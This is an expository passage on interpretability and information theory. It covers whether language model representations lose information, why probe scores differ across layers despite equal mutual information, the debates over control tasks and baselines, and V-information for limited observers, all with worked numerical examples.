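Nikolaou and colleagues proved their theorem for exact real numbers, but computers usually store a large model's vectors with 16 bits per number. Each vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. Beyond about 3,860 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share a last vector. Llama-3.1-8B accepts texts more than thirty times that long.

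Most of the texts in this count are meaningless strings of tokens. If real text took only 4 bits per token to specify, the same vector would have room for about 16,000 tokens. The limit also applies only to a single vector. Each additional token adds another 65,536 bits to the full set of vectors, so the number of possible texts never forces two of them to produce the same full set.

Some texts become hard to tell apart long before the vector is full. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, considered two texts that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. They proved that the last vectors of the two get arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. This happens because attention averages over tokens, and one more copy of a token hardly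 changes an average over hundreds. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) treats this as part of a wider tendency of transformers to mix their inputs too much as the models get deeper and the texts longer.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by comparing a string of 1s with the same string plus another 1. By about 50 digits, the difference between the last vectors was close to the smallest that the computer could represent. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Similarly, the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of code, with extra line breaks at the end of one.

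When two inputs share a vector, the information lost depends on the property being probed. If strings of 50 and 51 ones share a vector, nobody can tell from it whether the number of ones is even, but a probe for part of speech would be unaffected.

Von Strauss tested the effect of coarser rounding on a sample drawn from 100,000 texts and counted two vectors as colliding only if every bit was the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no collisions at 16 or 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits it had 1,713 colliding pairs, mainly in the deeper layers. The collisions probably occurred because Von Strauss spaced the rounding levels evenly over the full range of values in a layer, so a few very large values could make the steps too coarse for the rest. Even at 4 bits per number, each vector has 16,384 bits, and 17 bits are enough to number 100,000 texts, so lack of space can't explain the collisions.

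Rounding with step δ cannot make vectors at least m apart collide if δ < m/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. This is because rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, and the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the measured distances were consistent with this condition at 8 bits but violated it at 4 bits in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred.

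Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights changes the function that the network computes but leaves its output vectors at higher precision, so different inputs can still produce different vectors.

### When a few inputs collide

Strict injectivity therefore fails for the last vector of a real model, at least on long or repetitive texts. The data-processing argument survives if the loss is small. The information about T that the representation lacks is I(T;S|R), and

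I(T;S|R) = H(S|R) − H(S|R,T) ≤ H(S|R).

The loss can't be larger than the remaining uncertainty about which sentence went in. Fano's inequality limits that uncertainty for anyone who can usually recover the sentence. If there are M possible sentences and a decoder picks the wrong one with probability e, then

H(S|R) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the decoder is right. The second allows for the worst case when it is wrong, in which all the other sentences are equally likely.

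Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely sentences, about a million, and a decoder recovers 99% of them. The sentence has 20 bits of entropy, and the bound is 0.08 + 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.28 bits, so the representation lacks at most 0.28 bits about any property of the sentence. The bound is tighter for a property with few values. If the sentence determines which of 16 parts of speech a word has, the decoder's guess also gives the right part of speech at least 99% of the time. Applying Fano's inequality to the part of speech T instead of the sentence S then limits the loss to 0.08 + 0.01 × log₂ 15 ≈ 0.12 bits.

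The same calculation works for the recovery experiments, if their success rates hold for texts in general. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of 10-token texts. There are 50,257¹⁰ such texts, so specifying one takes up to 156 bits, and the bound leaves at most about 4 bits unresolved. Nuriyev and Kulp decoded expert selections with an error rate of 8.8%, which leaves at most about 2 bits of uncertainty per token, out of a possible 17.6. A better decoder could lower these upper limits. A decoder's failure doesn't show that information is missing, because another decoder might succeed.

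### Reports that networks compress their inputs

Some researchers say that networks discard information about their inputs during training. The idea comes from the information bottleneck principle, which says that a good representation L keeps as much information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about the rest of the input X. Such a representation minimises I(X;L) − βI(Y;L), where β sets the balance between these two goals. If trained networks did reduce I(X;L), they would have to merge inputs, and premise 4 would be false.

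Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, showed that I(X;L) is infinite for almost all weights in a network without random steps, if the input varies continuously and the activation function is strictly increasing and smooth. This is because a continuous input has infinitely many digits, and the layer preserves them.

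If the input has finitely many possible values, as texts of limited length do, I(X;L) stays constant as the weights change, except for sudden jumps. A jump can occur only when two inputs that had different vectors come to share one, or when two inputs that shared a vector come to have different ones.

A smooth decline in measured mutual information during training must therefore come from added noise or from the estimator. Goldfeld and colleagues, for example, traced one such decline to coarse bins. Amjad and Geiger conclude that when the true mutual information is infinite, estimates reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information itself.

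Vectors can come to vary in fewer directions without any of them merging. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100 texts, continued each with 1,000 different tokens, and examined the resulting vectors in GPT-2 Small. From the first layer to the eleventh, the vectors' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, fell from 20.8 to 15.6, while the average smallest distance between them rose from 1.9 to 3.9.

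In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that language models learn by lossy compression. They followed OLMo2 7B through its training, using checkpoints released by its developers. The estimated information about the input first rose and then slowly fell, as the information bottleneck theory predicts.

The estimate discards detail in several steps. It scales every vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction, and assigns each vector partly to every one of a set of random reference points on the sphere. Points in similar directions get larger shares, and a temperature setting determines how sharply the shares differ. Averaging the shares over all tokens gives a probability distribution, and averaging them over the tokens with a given input label gives a distribution for that label. The estimate is the entropy of the overall distribution minus the average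 entropy of the label distributions. The label is usually the current token, sometimes with up to three tokens before it, and never the whole text.

This estimate can fall while the vectors stay distinct. For example, there might be two equally likely tokens, each with one vector, and two reference points. If the first vector has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second has 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy for each token alone is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. If training moves the vectors closer together and the shares become 0.6 and 0.4 for the first and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, the estimate drops to 0.03 bits. The true mutual information is 1 bit in both cases because the vectors still differ.

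Conklin and colleagues say they don't claim to estimate the entropy of the true distribution of the vectors, only a quantity that allows comparisons on the same data. During training, a coarse measure of direction becomes less able to separate the vectors of different tokens. This separation may still matter for how well a model works. Across 47 models, the ratio of estimated information about the following token to estimated information about the current one correlated with benchmark scores at 0.52. The exact mutual information couldn't have produced such a correlation, because each vector in an injective decoder-only model identifies its own token, however well the model performs.

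## Why probe scores differ when the information is the same

Probes trained on different layers of a language model get different scores, even though each layer keeps all or nearly all of the information in the text. This can happen because a probe's loss is the sum of two quantities, only one of which depends on how much information the vectors contain.

### Loss and excess loss

Given a vector r, a probe assigns a probability q(t|r) to each value t of the property. Researchers usually train it to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over labelled examples, which is the same penalty as in the card-guessing game. If p(t|r) is the true probability, the expected loss is

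H_q(T|R) = E[−log₂ q(T|R)]
= E[−log₂ p(T|R)] + E[log₂ (p(T|R) / q(T|R))]
= H(T|R) + E[KL(p(·|R) ‖ q(·|R))].

H(T|R) is the loss of the ideal observer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits of loss from predicting with probabilities q when the true ones are p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. Its average over all vectors is the probe's excess loss, D.

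Suppose that, given a vector for the word "love", the true probability that the word is a noun is 0.9, but the probe assigns 0.7. The ideal observer's expected loss is 0.47 bits. The probe's is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 1.74 ≈ 0.64 bits, so its excess loss is 0.17 bits.

Because D can't be negative, Pimentel and colleagues could use a probe's loss to calculate a lower bound on the mutual information, I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R). Their figure of 3.38 bits for English parts of speech is one such bound.

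If no layer loses information about T, then H(T|R) is the same at every layer, and the difference in loss between layers i and j is

H_q(T|Rᵢ) − H_q(T|Rⱼ) = Dᵢ − Dⱼ.

The earlier encoders A and B show how large this difference can be. Both give every sentence its own pair of numbers, so H(T|R) is zero for both. With encoder B, a linear probe can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero with large enough weights. With encoder A, the lowest loss it can reach is 1 bit, which it gets by giving "noun" and "verb" a probability of one half each, whatever the numbers are. The excess loss is therefore 1 bit for encoder A and almost zero for encoder B.

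A probe can have a high excess loss because no probe of its type can compute the right function, as with encoder A, or because it had too few examples or too little training to find that function. In both cases the excess loss depends on the vectors as well as the probe, since the same linear probe fails with encoder A and succeeds with encoder B.

Many researchers report accuracy instead of loss, which makes the excess harder to see. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derived the range of mutual information estimates that a given accuracy allows. Suppose there are 16 equally common labels, and a probe gets 90% right and always gives the correct label a probability of at least 1%. By their formula, the estimate could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 3.9 bits, depending on how confident the probe is. In their experiments,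 accuracy followed the estimate much more closely than the formula guarantees.

### Control tasks and the case for simple probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe with a high score has found linguistic structure in the representation or has just learned the task. To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Love" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence where it appears. No network could have learned these labels in advance, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

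They tested ELMo, an earlier language model with two layers that combine words with their context, using 45 parts of speech and about 40,000 training sentences. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three probes on the first of these layers.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
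| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real labels may therefore come from a greater ability to memorise. Dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably raise their selectivity. Using fewer hidden units or less training data worked better for part of speech.

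Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, and use its identity as a shortcut to the part of speech.

They also replaced ELMo's context layers with untrained ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that training made no difference. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer.

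*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about this work, argues for restraint with a camera analogy. Training a network to classify a camera's pictures doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify them. The post also describes a toy representation that doesn't distinguish between two parts of speech. If the vectors also identify the word, a flexible probe can memorise each word's part of speech and score highly despite the missing distinction.

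Hewitt and Liang had already noted that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. They therefore compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests. The linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 even on the network with untrained context layers, although that network used ELMo's trained word vectors, which may explain much of the score.

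A second problem is that the representation does contain information about the random labels, because it identifies the word and the word determines the label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper supported the opposite conclusion.

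Researchers have since adapted control tasks to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Vectors from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

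### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues called Hewitt and Liang's question a "false dichotomy". If the aim is to estimate I(T;R), a lower loss always gives a tighter bound, so researchers should choose the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is. A researcher who deliberately uses a weak probe risks blaming the representation for the probe's failure, as with a linear probe on encoder A.

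In a milder case from Hewitt and Liang, the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A simple bilinear probe got 89.0% right, and a probe with one hidden layer got 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang accepted that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that a linear probe can fail even when the structure is there.

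Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the design of control tasks. A word can have several parts of speech, but a control task gives each word only one label. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising, since learning a language involves memorising words.

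The strongest probe, meaning the one that predicts best, isn't always the largest. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a neural network with two hidden layers did worse than a linear probe on vectors that only recorded which words a caption contained. The network could represent every function the linear probe could, but training didn't find one that predicted as well.

### What a perfect probe would show

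Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rewriting the loss as

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + D.

A low loss can come from high mutual information, I(T;R), which they interpret as a rich representation, or from a low excess loss, which they interpret as a probe that has learned the task. The equation separates the two, but I(T;R) can't explain a difference between layers if it is the same at all of them. A low excess loss can also be due to the encoder, as with encoder B, which arranges its numbers in a way that is convenient for the probe.

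The same decomposition clarifies what selectivity measures. Let C be the random label, and measure selectivity as the loss on C minus the loss on T. Someone who knows the vector and the table of random labels knows C, so H(C|R) = 0, and

H_q(C|R) − H_q(T|R) = D_C − D_T − H(T|R).

Zhu and Rudzicz treat the random labels as independent of the representation, which doesn't fit Hewitt and Liang's control task. Correcting this doesn't affect comparisons between layers, because the entropies are the same for every layer in both versions. Selectivity measured in bits therefore varies between layers only because the real and random labels are easier to learn from some layers than from others.

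A perfect probe has no excess loss, so its loss would be H(T|S) at every layer of an injective network, trained or untrained, and also on encrypted text. The differences that researchers wanted to study would disappear. Pimentel accepted this a few months later in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which states that purely optimising for performance "does not tell us anything about the representations".

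They found that comparing representations using only the simplest probes is also misleading. A one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 for all others. On common tasks, the simplest probes did better with one-hot vectors than with BERT's, even though one-hot vectors don't encode more grammar, because such probes can use little more than the word's identity.

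Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues proposed plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity and comparing the best accuracy that each representation allows at each level of complexity. They tried several measures of complexity, including the size of a linear probe's weights and its ability to memorise shuffled labels. They acknowledged that a choice of prior could favour some probes over others. Pimentel and Cotterell later proposed measuring the complexity of the task instead.

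Restricting probes to linear ones doesn't settle the dispute either. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two variables through random functions and an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. But at a width of 1,024, a linear function of the two variables accounted for 99% of the variation in the vectors of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and about 20% in those of the untrained network.

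Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, looked for a less arbitrary way to choose a family of probes. They proved, under some technical conditions, that if two models always give the same output scores, their final vectors differ only by an invertible linear transformation and a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to make the same predictions after any such change. The only families with this property and a limited number of adjustable parameters are polynomials up to some fixed degree. (More exactly, the families must be finite-dimensional linear spaces.)

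Linear probes have degree 1. A probe of degree 2 can label all four of encoder A's sentences correctly with the score ½ − (R₁ − R₂)², which is positive when the numbers match and negative when they don't. But Lee and Kondor's theorem doesn't determine which degree to use, and their argument about equivalent models applies to the final layer.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probe scores need a baseline, but they changed the vectors instead of the labels. A control function c removes something from the representation, and a second probe then predicts the property from what remains. The gain is the extra mutual information that the full representation has:

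G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

Because c(R) is computed from R, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative.

Their control functions keep only the word. If each vector is unique, some function maps it to the word W it stands for, and a table can then replace W with a fixed vector. If each word has its own vector in the table, c(R) has the same mutual information with T as W does. R has the same as the sentence, by the earlier theorem, so

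G = I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S|W).

The gain is the information that the sentence adds about a word's part of speech for someone who already knows the word. If one word in ten is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, like "love", every other word has a single part of speech, and the context always resolves the ambiguity, the gain is 0.1 bits. The gain depends on how people use words, and it is the same for every network that preserves the sentence. For a decoder-only model, the gain is measured from the text up to the word instead of the whole sentence, but it is still a fact about language.

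In practice, researchers can only subtract one probe's loss from another's. The estimate is

H_q(T|c(R)) − H_q(T|R) = G + D_c − D_R,

where D_c is the excess loss of the probe on the baseline and D_R that of the probe on the full representation. The estimate falls below zero whenever D_R exceeds D_c by more than the true gain.

### BERT and fastText in eleven languages

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT. Their main baseline was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector that reflects its letter sequences. They took each loss from the best of 50 neural-network probes.

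They tested part of speech and the dependency label, which is the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both words. The table gives losses and gains in bits, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Language | Training words | Part of speech: BERT loss | Part of speech: fastText loss | Part of speech: gain | Dependency label: gain |
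|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
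| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

(Training words are those for part of speech. The dependency data had slightly fewer.)

BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, and the largest gain was in English, at 0.55 bits, or about 12% of the label's entropy.

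The true gain for Turkish cannot be negative, so the estimate of −0.13 bits means that the BERT probe's excess loss was at least 0.13 bits higher than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. A function that recovers the word from BERT's vector may exist, but a probe may need a great many examples to learn it, whereas fastText provides a vector for the word directly.

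Their appendix allows a rough estimate of the excess. Based on counts of how often each Turkish word occurred with each label, someone who knew only the word would have 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its label. If that figure is right, an ideal observer with BERT's vector would have at most 0.08 bits left, so at least 0.28 of the probe's 0.36 bits were excess. However, the 0.08 figure is too low, because a word that occurs only once looks unambiguous.

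Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with one-hot vectors. In Tamil, they estimated BERT's gain as −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors. If fastText and one-hot vectors both keep every word distinct, the true gain over each is the same, and the 1.1-bit gap between the estimates is entirely due to the probes' excess loss. With one-hot vectors, a probe can only guess the label of a word that didn't occur in training, whereas fastText can place such a word near similar ones.

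The positive estimates are no more reliable than the negative ones, because each loss is an upper limit on an entropy, and the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. The English figure of 0.16 bits shows that the BERT probe did better than the fastText probe, but not how much information the context adds. Pimentel and colleagues treated the losses as if they measured information when they concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. The negative gains better support their call to define ease of extraction.

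Training separate probes on a layer and its baseline also puts deeper layers at a disadvantage. As Garg explains, a layer that adds context may still score worse than the baseline if the word's identity is harder to get from it. Hewitt's conditional probing avoids this by giving one probe the baseline alone and another both the baseline and the layer.

### Layer curves that peak in the middle

Probe scores often rise towards the middle of a network and then fall. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), the scores of linear probes on six language models started at chance, peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the layers, and then fell by 7 to 12 percentage points by the final layer.

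If probe scores measured mutual information, the data-processing inequality would be violated whenever the score for a layer's full set of vectors was higher than the score for an earlier layer's. A higher score for a single word's vector would not necessarily violate it.

Choi and colleagues explain the peak by treating the probe's result as a variational bound, a lower limit that gets closer to the true value as the probe improves. The estimate at layer i is I(T;Rᵢ) − Dᵢ, where I(T;Rᵢ) is the layer's information about the property and Dᵢ is the probe's excess loss compared with an ideal observer. If three layers each have 1 bit of information and a linear probe's excess losses are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 bits, the estimates are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 bits. When every layer has the same information, the estimate peaks where the linear probe comes closest to the ideal observer.

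They tested this explanation on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, by predicting which of 76 words a short recording contained. They used linear probes, probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and probes that included all the remaining layers of XLS-R and trained them. The linear probes' estimates peaked in the middle layers. Probes with a hidden layer gave higher estimates, and training the remaining layers gave the highest. The later layers therefore still had word information that the linear probes couldn't use.

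Their third method becomes less powerful with depth because fewer layers remain to train. Its estimates dropped steeply near the end of the network, where it is almost a linear probe. Choi and colleagues also averaged each layer's vectors over time, and the average at one layer can have more information than the average at the layer below, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the inequality.

The shape of the curve also depended on the task. When Choi and colleagues kept only words with many recordings, which left fewer words to choose between, the peak in the linear estimates shrank. When they predicted speech sounds instead of words, there was no peak.

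The margin between classes has been proposed as a measure of how good a representation is. If a linear probe separates two equally common classes with a gap of d between their scores, its estimate of the information is provably less than e⁻ᵈ nats (about 1.44e⁻ᵈ bits) from the true value. A gap of 3 limits the error to about 0.07 bits. But multiplying the probe's weights by 10 also multiplies the gap by 10, so the bound can distinguish between layers only if something limits the size of the weights.

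Estimates from methods other than probes can violate the inequality too. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews studies that plot a layer's estimated information about the input against its estimated information about the label. Many of them sorted each neuron's output into bins. The inequality applies to the exact outputs but not to the binned ones, because no layer computes its outputs from the previous layer's bins.

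Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and a neuron outputs 0.1 for nouns and 0.4 for verbs. The next layer doubles these numbers to 0.2 and 0.8. If we estimate information by sorting the outputs into two bins, one below 0.5 and one above, the first layer's outputs fall in the same bin, so it appears to have no information about the part of speech. The second layer's outputs fall in different bins, so it appears to have 1 bit. Both layers have 1 bit, and the estimates differ only because doubling moved the verb output past 0.5.

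The number of neurons also affects the estimate. Geiger describes a network in which a layer with 2 neurons came before one with 12. The narrower layer had fewer possible combinations of bins, and its estimated information about the input was lower throughout training, even though the wider layer got all its information through it.

A probe tested on new data can overestimate the mutual information only by chance, since its expected loss is never below H(T|R). Binning and similar methods have no such guarantee, and their estimates can also be far too low. Geiger cites a digit classifier with a reported accuracy of 96.93%, for which the mutual information between the last layer and the digit was estimated at about 1. If the ten digits are equally common, that accuracy requires at least about 3 bits, by Fano's inequality.

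Using a somewhat stronger probe doesn't always remove the peak. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose until layer 20 and fell over the last eight layers, with both linear and nonlinear probes. This doesn't show that the last layers lost information, because the nonlinear probes may have had an excess loss there too. Other properties give the opposite curve. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores for meaning were weak around the middle of the network, where the particular words had the most influence, and improved only in later layers.

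## Information for an observer with limited computing power

A probe's excess loss is an error when estimating mutual information. But it is also the part of the loss that depends on how the network arranges its vectors, which is a reason to include it when measuring information for an observer with limited computing power.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) do this in *Conditional probing* by rejecting premise 2. They replace mutual information with V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced for observers with limited computing power.

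### A fixed family of predictors

V is the set of predictors the observer may use. Each predictor f takes a vector r and assigns a probability f[r](t) to every value t of the property. It must also assign probabilities when it receives no vector, which Xu and colleagues write as f[∅]. For linear probes, V contains one predictor for every possible setting of the weights.

V-entropy is the lowest expected loss that the observer can reach with these predictors:

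H_V(T|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](T)] with the vector,
H_V(T) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](T)] without it.

Here inf, the infimum over all f in V, is the value that the best predictors reach or come arbitrarily close to. V-information is the reduction in loss that the vector allows:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R).

The expectations are taken over the true distribution. Like the ideal observer, this observer knows the joint distribution of vectors and labels, but it can use that knowledge only to choose a predictor from V.

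Xu and colleagues add a condition called optional ignorance. For any probabilities that a predictor in V can output, V must also contain a predictor that outputs them for every input. Without this condition, V-information could be negative. Suppose the observer may guess 50–50 without a vector, but with one must give "noun" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the vector's first number. With encoder A from the four-sentence example, the first number is unrelated to the part of speech, so the forced guesses have an average log loss of 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing 50–50. The V-information would be 1 − 1.74 = −0.74 bits. Optional ignorance lets the observer keep guessing 50–50, so V-information is never negative. Linear probes with a constant term meet the condition, because setting all the other weights to zero makes their output the same for every vector.

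If V contains every possible predictor, the observer can choose the one that outputs the true probabilities p(t|r). This predictor has zero excess loss, so H_V(T|R) = H(T|R), and V-information equals mutual information. The data-processing argument then applies.

For a smaller family, let D_V be the lowest excess loss that any predictor in V can reach. If the predictors can also match the overall frequencies of the labels, as linear probes with a constant term can, then H_V(T) = H(T) and

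I_V(R→T) = I(T;R) − D_V.

V-information therefore can't exceed mutual information for such probes. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) infers from this that vectors with a given amount of linear V-information must have at least that much mutual information. In a network that loses no information, I(T;R) is the same at every layer, so any difference in V-information between layers comes from a difference in D_V.

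Measuring V-information hardly changes the calculation in a probing experiment. The figure of 3.38 bits that Pimentel and colleagues found for English parts of speech is also an estimate of the V-information that BERT's vectors provide to the kind of neural-network probe they trained. Unlike mutual information, V-information can differ from one network to another.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate from N examples is probably close to the true value if V isn't too flexible and its predictors never give the correct label a probability too close to zero. For many families, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. No similar guarantee exists for mutual information between labels and vectors with thousands of numbers without further assumptions about their distribution.

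Hewitt and colleagues measured V-information in ELMo with linear probes. For dependency labels, the first and second context layers had 0.99 and 0.81 bits more, respectively, than the word vectors below them. Part of the rise at the first layer could be mutual information that each word's vector gained from neighbouring words. But if both context layers preserve the whole sentence, the drop of 0.18 bits between them comes entirely from a larger D_V, which means the second layer's vectors suit linear probes less well.

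### How decryption creates usable information

Xu and colleagues use encryption to show why a measure for real observers shouldn't obey the data-processing inequality. Suppose an intercepted message orders either an attack or a retreat, with equal probability, and the plaintext makes clear which. The plaintext and the ciphertext then each have 1 bit of mutual information with the order.

Now let V be a set of ordinary text classifiers. They can read the order from the plaintext, so its V-information is close to 1 bit. None of them can break the cipher, so the V-information of the ciphertext is close to zero. If d is the decryption function and C the ciphertext, then

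I_V(d(C)→T) > I_V(C→T) ≈ 0.

Decryption is a function applied to the ciphertext, and it has raised the V-information by about 1 bit while leaving the mutual information unchanged.

Xu and colleagues use RSA, in which the public key determines the private key. Decryption therefore supplies only computation, although a sceptic might count the private key as new information.

V-information is written with an arrow, I_V(R→T), because unlike mutual information it can depend on the direction of prediction. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding the primes from their product is hard. The primes and their product determine each other, and the mutual information is the same in both directions. But for an observer limited to fast methods, the V-information from the primes to the product is much higher than from the product to the primes.

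Hewitt and colleagues compare BERT to the decryption function, since it too does work on its input that makes some properties easier to predict.

### Linear predictors and the two encoders

The decryption example relies on the assumption that RSA is hard to break, which nobody has proved. The four-sentence example, in which both encoders have 1 bit of mutual information with the part of speech of "love", needs no such assumption.

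Let V be the set of logistic predictors, the type of linear probe that outputs probabilities. Such a predictor computes a score z = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + b and gives "noun" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Without a vector, the best predictor gives each label a probability of one half, so H_V(T) = 1 bit.

For each sentence, define the margin m as z if "love" is a noun and −z if it is a verb. The loss on that sentence is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is below 1 bit if the margin is positive and above 1 bit if it is negative. With encoder A, the nouns have the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the verbs have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The four margins are

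b, w₁ + w₂ + b, −(w₂ + b) and −(w₁ + b).

They always add up to zero, so the predictor can't gain on one sentence without losing the same amount of margin on others. The losses don't cancel in the same way. The loss curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, so a negative margin costs more than an equally large positive margin saves. The average loss is therefore at least the loss at the average margin:

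average loss ≥ log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit.

Equality requires all four margins to be zero, which happens only if w₁ = w₂ = b = 0. The best linear predictor for encoder A therefore gives each value of T probability 1/2, so H_V(T|R) is 1 bit and I_V(R→T) is 0.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that a linear probe can label three of encoder A's four sentences correctly, because a probe can label most sentences correctly and still have a high average loss. One such probe, with w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b = 0.5, has margins of 0.5 for three sentences and −1.5 for the fourth. Its log loss is 0.68 bits on each of the three and 2.45 bits on the one it gets wrong. The average is 1.13 bits, which is more than the 1 bit it would lose by giving each label a probability of 1/2.

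With encoder B, the first number is 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs. Setting w₁ = −2a, w₂ = 0 and b = a gives every sentence a margin of a, so the average loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The table shows what happens as the weights grow.

| a | Average loss, in bits | Reduction from 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Finite weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero itself, so the infimum is 0 and I_V(R→T) = 1 bit. Limiting the size of the weights would define a smaller family and lower the V-information.

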